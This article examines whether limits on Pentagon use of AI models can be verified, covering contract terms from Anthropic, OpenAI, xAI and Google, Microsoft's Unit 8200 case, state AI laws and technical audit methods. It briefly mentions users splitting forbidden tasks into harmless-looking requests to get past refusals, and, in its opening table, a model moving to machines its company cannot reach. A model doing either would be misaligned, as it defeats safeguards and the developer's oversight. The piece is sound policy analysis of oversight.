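| Usage policy | The same, or the company quietly exempts a customer | Agency staff for the use, company managers for the exemption |
| Trained refusals | The company supplies a version that refuses less, or users split a forbidden task into harmless-looking requests | The engineers who trained that version, and the users |
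| Control of servers and logs | The model moves to machines the company cannot reach | Whoever runs the network |

Outsiders can test what the public version of a model refuses, but not the version on a classified network. Refusals are also limited because a model usually processes one conversation at a time. A request to summarise a phone call looks the same to it whether the analyst has one suspect's calls or a whole city's.

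Contractors make a breach even harder to detect. The Pentagon often uses AI models inside another company's software, so the model's developer deals with that contractor, which knows more about the operation and may not be free to discuss it. Asking questions can also hurt the developer. When an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about one operation, the Pentagon treated the question as a reason to distrust the company.

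### What xAI, OpenAI and Google agreed

Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported on 23 February that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic was refusing. A defence official confirmed this, so outsiders know little about the agreement beyond that phrase, which came from the customer, the Pentagon.

OpenAI disclosed much more in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the day after Anthropic's deadline. The company named three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". The contract clauses it printed are looser. The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes", and the clause on autonomous weapons applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The main policy on the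 subject, a 2023 Pentagon directive, requires "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force, along with testing and senior review, but does not ban autonomous weapons, so on a strict reading the clause may forbid very little.

The surveillance clause first ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Within days, on 2 March, OpenAI added a clause that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system to spy on Americans at home, including through personal data the government buys. OpenAI also said it had been assured that military intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The word "intentionally" still leaves room for incidental surveillance, as when an agency targets a foreigner and collects the messages Americans send him.

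OpenAI relies more on controlling how its model is deployed than on the wording of its limits. It runs the model only in the cloud, keeps its own filters around it, and has security-cleared engineers and safety researchers working with the government. It says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two prohibitions, so OpenAI is probably right that it will see more of how its model is used than Anthropic did.

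OpenAI's cleared employees cannot tell the public about classified uses. If they found a breach, the only remedy the company mentions is ending the contract. Before doing that, it would have to consider how the Pentagon had just treated a supplier that crossed it. OpenAI also argues that its model cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a copy of the model on the device itself. That doesn't rule out a model in the cloud choosing targets for somebody else to strike.

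Google also signed a classified AI deal with the Pentagon in April. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the terms allowed "any lawful government purpose" without the restrictions Anthropic had insisted on. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) adds that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own.

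A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the consensus that AI should not be used for surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight" (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, Washington Examiner, 2026). The statement describes how AI should be used, but Google did not promise to act if it is used otherwise. The condition about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons.

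In February, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, Tom's Hardware reported. A company that declines to build a weapon can still license a model that its customer may try to use in one.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with Nvidia, Google, SpaceX and other companies for its classified networks (Setty, 2026, *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use*). Having more suppliers makes the Pentagon less constrained by any one company's limits.

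### Three kinds of wording

Anthropic's contract named the forbidden uses. The best argument for naming them is that the ban applies even to uses the law allows, and that a single leaked document might prove a breach. The weakness is that someone has to decide when surveillance becomes "mass", and the Pentagon objects to a supplier making that decision.

OpenAI tied its limits to existing law. Elected legislators wrote that law, courts have interpreted much of it, and a government customer can accept it without giving a supplier a veto. A company that gets such a contract can put its own staff and filters where they may do some good, which a company that walks away cannot. OpenAI says its contract refers to today's laws and policies, so later changes would not loosen it. However, the published wording gives a date only for the 2023 directive, in a sentence about testing, and the clause about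 human control has no date. Unpublished parts of the contract may settle this.

A limit tied to law also depends on how the government interprets that law, and the interpretation can be secret. In 2013 Snowden's documents revealed that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. The surveillance court had secretly accepted that a terrorism statute allowed this, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the statute did not.

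The case for "any lawful use" terms is partly about candour, because a supplier that can't see what happens on a classified network avoids making promises it can't keep. It is also partly democratic, because the public knows that the law is its only protection and can press legislators to improve it. But the law sets few limits so far, and Axios reported in April that Congress was far from passing any on military AI. Under these terms, an employee who saw the model used in a way that alarmed her would have no breach to report unless the use was illegal.

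The named prohibition is the most useful of these for checking, because an insider can recognise a breach without a legal opinion. But that helps the public only if the insider can talk about it.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's dealings with an Israeli intelligence unit show how a company can find out that a government has broken its terms of service. Microsoft provided the unit with cloud computing, mainly storage, under standard terms that prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

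On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the NSA, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The reporters interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources, and the Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the documents suggested that 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were in the Netherlands by July, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza, while others said the system had saved Israeli lives. Microsoft replied that it had not known of any such surveillance.

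Microsoft had already investigated once and announced in May 2025, after interviewing dozens of employees and reading documents, that it had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms (Microsoft, 2025). It warned that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. This was accurate but irrelevant, because the calls were on Microsoft's own servers.

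Microsoft would not look at the data itself. It has a good reason not to open customers' content in investigations of this kind, because other customers want the same privacy. On 15 August it hired the law firm Covington & Burling, which worked with outside technical consultants and examined only Microsoft's business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages.

On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company's business records contained evidence for "elements" of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Dutch storage and of AI services. He announced that Microsoft had disabled specified subscriptions, and he thanked the Guardian, whose sources "had information we could not access". Some of these records presumably existed in May as well, but by August journalists had told the investigators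 what to look for.

Microsoft's cut-off came seven weeks after the article. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces the Guardian's finding that the unit appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of publication, reportedly intending to put them on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance, but the surveillance itself did not stop. The company kept its other work for the ministry, including cybersecurity.

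The decision also cost Microsoft little. In internal documents from 2023, the company had estimated that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Even $100 million a year would have been less than 0.05 percent of its revenue, so the cut-off is weak evidence of what Microsoft would do if an important customer broke its terms.

Outsiders also learned less than Microsoft did. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* does not identify the unit, list the disabled services or explain why the first review found nothing. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups had asked the company to suspend all business that contributed to abuses, and in May 2026 EFF joined a letter asking it to publish its findings. EFF later complained that the public had to infer whether Microsoft's reported dismissal of its general manager in Israel was connected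 to the investigation.

As one of its follow-up steps, Microsoft is reviewing how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. An intelligence source had told the reporters that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had fairly clear indications of what the unit was storing. This suggests a wider problem, because a company can sincerely deny knowing something that its cleared employees are not allowed to tell their managers. Microsoft has not said that this happened.

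### Who else could look

Publishing contract terms is the easiest check. Once OpenAI published its contract clauses, anyone could compare them with the company's red lines, and two days later the company tightened the clauses. OpenAI said only that it wanted to be clear, but the timing suggests that public scrutiny contributed. Published terms show outsiders what a company could object to, but not whether the customer complies.

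An outside auditor can find what a company's first review missed, as Covington did for Microsoft. But Microsoft chose and paid the firm, and published only a summary of the result. On a classified network, an auditor would also need security clearances and the customer's consent.

Inspectors who already hold clearances would avoid some of these problems. The Pentagon's inspector general or Congress's Government Accountability Office could examine the logs and publish a sentence or two on whether officials had kept to the contract. The oversight board's 2014 report on PRISM showed that people with access to secrets can inform the public without exposing operations. However, inspectors general have limited independence because the president can dismiss them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's and more than a dozen others. The Government Accountability Office is better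 protected because only Congress can remove its head.

Congressional committees can also demand classified briefings. They currently have better access than anyone else outside the executive branch, but there is no statute on military AI against which to judge the answers they get. They depend on officials to tell them what to ask about, and what they learn in closed session mostly remains confidential.

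Company staff are the most likely to speak up, as they have at Google. In 2018 employees objected to Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. Several resigned, and Google did not renew the contract. According to Fortune (2026), close to 600 employees signed a letter against the classified agreement in 2026, but management went ahead. About 4,000 had signed in 2018, when the company had less than half as many employees, so the share of staff who signed fell from nearly 5 percent to about 0.3 percent. Google had rivals ready to take the work in both years.

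These letters show that a deal exists or is coming, but they show much less about how the military uses the model, because few signatories will ever have access to a classified network. Outsiders learn something from a resignation only if the person explains it, and Yahoo's head of security gave no explanation when he left over the email scanner.

### State AI laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These laws hardly cover government use of AI models.

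All three concern "catastrophic risk", which is roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons such as biological ones, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Mass surveillance is not on the list. The California law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government", as do the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

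These laws could in theory cover an autonomous weapon that unlawfully killed more than 50 people, but a state would first have to establish that the federal government had acted unlawfully. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and all three laws let developers redact published documents to protect national security.

The disclosure rules have another gap. When developers release a new model, they must publish any "generally applicable" restrictions on its use. A special exemption for the Pentagon is not generally applicable, so a developer could presumably leave it out.

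Illinois law comes closest to a real check. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the report. This would be better than Microsoft's arrangement with Covington, but the audit covers the developer's safety plan, not its government contracts.

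The whistleblower rules are equally narrow. California's rules protect employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act to the authorities or to certain colleagues. The Illinois General Assembly adopted similar wording. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers, although ordinary employment law offers some protection. An engineer who reported that a model was being used to monitor Americans would not be reporting a catastrophic risk under these definitions, and no state law can authorise her to disclose classified information.

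All three states can fine a developer for breaking its own published safety plan, up to $1 million for a first violation. If a company wrote its limits on military use into that plan, the state might be able to fine the company for breaking them. No state requires companies to include such limits, and a court might find that they lie outside the law's purpose.

### Proof from the machines

Technical proof could in principle replace some of this trust. Apple uses hardware proofs to show which program a server started, and researchers have proposed ways to extend them to AI models.

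In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Christoph Schnabl and colleagues run a safety test in a sealed part of a processor. The auditor can verify the result without seeing the model, and the developer cannot see the test questions. The researchers built a working prototype with Llama 3.1, one of Meta's open models. Such a test can show how a model behaves during the test, but not what a customer does with it afterwards.

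A 2025 paper by Adam Karvonen and colleagues describes DiFR, a method for checking whether a recorded answer came from the claimed model. An inspector reruns the request on a trusted copy of the model, using the same random seed, and compares the words. A few hundred words are enough to detect a heavily compressed model. An inspector might also catch an agency running a version without its safety training, but only if the agency keeps accurate and complete logs.

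The broadest proposal is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, which combines security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and human sources such as whistleblowers. They wrote it for treaties between states and warned that many of the technologies still had to be built or stress-tested. A military customer would also have to let outsiders attach the monitoring devices to its computers.

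None of these methods can detect the purpose of a model's use. Whether summarising a phone call is part of mass surveillance depends on what the agency does with the other calls, which the chip does not record. The amount of use might be a clue, as storage in the Netherlands was in Microsoft's case. An agency that summarised a million calls a day, at 1,500 tokens (word fragments) each, would use 1.5 billion tokens a day, 15 times what a thousand analysts would use at 100,000 tokens each. But 300,000 office staff using 5,000 tokens each would use just as many. To tell these apart, inspectors would need separate totals for each office, and the Pentagon would have to agree to provide them.
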